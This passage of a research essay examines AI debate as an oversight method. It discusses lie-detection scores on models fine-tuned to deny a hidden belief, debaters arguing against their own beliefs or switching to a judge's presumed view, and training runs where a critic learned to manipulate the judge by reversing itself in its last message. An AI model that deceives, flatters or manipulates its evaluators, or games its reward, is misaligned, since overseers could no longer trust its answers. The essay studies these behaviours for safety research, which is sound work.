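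The score of a detector that reads the model's internal activity as it answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another AI model that read the hidden reasoning scored 0.82 on the fine-tuned models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

One of the fine-tuned models was trained to act on the belief that the user is a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it writes *allée*, the feminine form. The French verb form depends on the speaker's gender, and the model hasn't extended its lie that far. The example shows why an opponent should choose questions whose answers depend on the lie, but not that liars usually forget such connections, because this model was trained to act on the belief it denies.

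### Arguing against a belief

Few debate experiments check whether the debater on the wrong side believes what it says. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured its models' beliefs before they debated. The researchers asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each. They then reworded the questions and dropped those where any model changed its answer, which left 145. Each model debated the others on both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

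When they argued for what they believed, all four models had higher Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own beliefs could also explain the result. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. If it shared many of the debaters' beliefs, arguing for them would be easier even if lying took no extra effort.

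However, when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for each side, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI. They didn't measure how much computation the models used or test whether the models' false positions stayed consistent under questioning.

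When the models could choose a side and the researchers described a judge who would disagree with them, they also often defended the judge's presumed view instead of their own. They rarely switched without that description. This is a step toward a human simulator, which would answer every question from the judge's beliefs, but it is still some way from one.

### Debaters that train to win

The results on unspoken choices and on arguing against beliefs all come from prompted models, as does the experiment where judges did worse with a few checks. Cooney and colleagues gave their 13 models extra training, but those models learned from written examples and never competed. None of these results shows what a model would learn from being rewarded for winning debates.

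Experiments with that kind of training are still scarce. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes one from Google DeepMind. Alice proposes a solution to a maths problem, Bob criticises it, and another language model reads the exchange and judges whether Alice was right, and that judgement is the reward. The paper reports that debate reduced reward hacking compared with training Alice alone in front of the same judge. In reward hacking, a model earns reward by exploiting the judge instead of doing the task well.

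Training runs from July 2026 used a similar game and had mixed results. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed solutions to competition maths problems, a copy of it criticised them, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training. They improved more than when the proposer faced the judge without a critic, but less than when the reward was based on the correct answers.

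Meanwhile, the critic learned to manipulate the judge. In the four-message version, it would first say that a solution looked right, then condemn it harshly in its last message, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the proposals kept improving. These runs used a single random seed, so the comparison between methods is tentative.

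The critic's change of mind is a contradiction on the path the debate took, where the judge could see it, and training still rewarded it. Path consistency constrains a liar only if the judge penalises contradictions, and this judge didn't do so reliably. The experiment measured the accuracy of the proposals and of the judge's verdicts. It did not measure consistency across branches, and its debates never split a claim into subclaims. Guan and Hou did train debaters on trees of subclaims, but their provers changed too little for the results to show what kind of lying training would favour.

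A more direct experiment would train debaters to win recursive debates, then copy the debates partway through, as Baldelli and colleagues did with Hangman. Opening a different branch in each copy and comparing the results would show whether the debaters had learned to lie adaptively.
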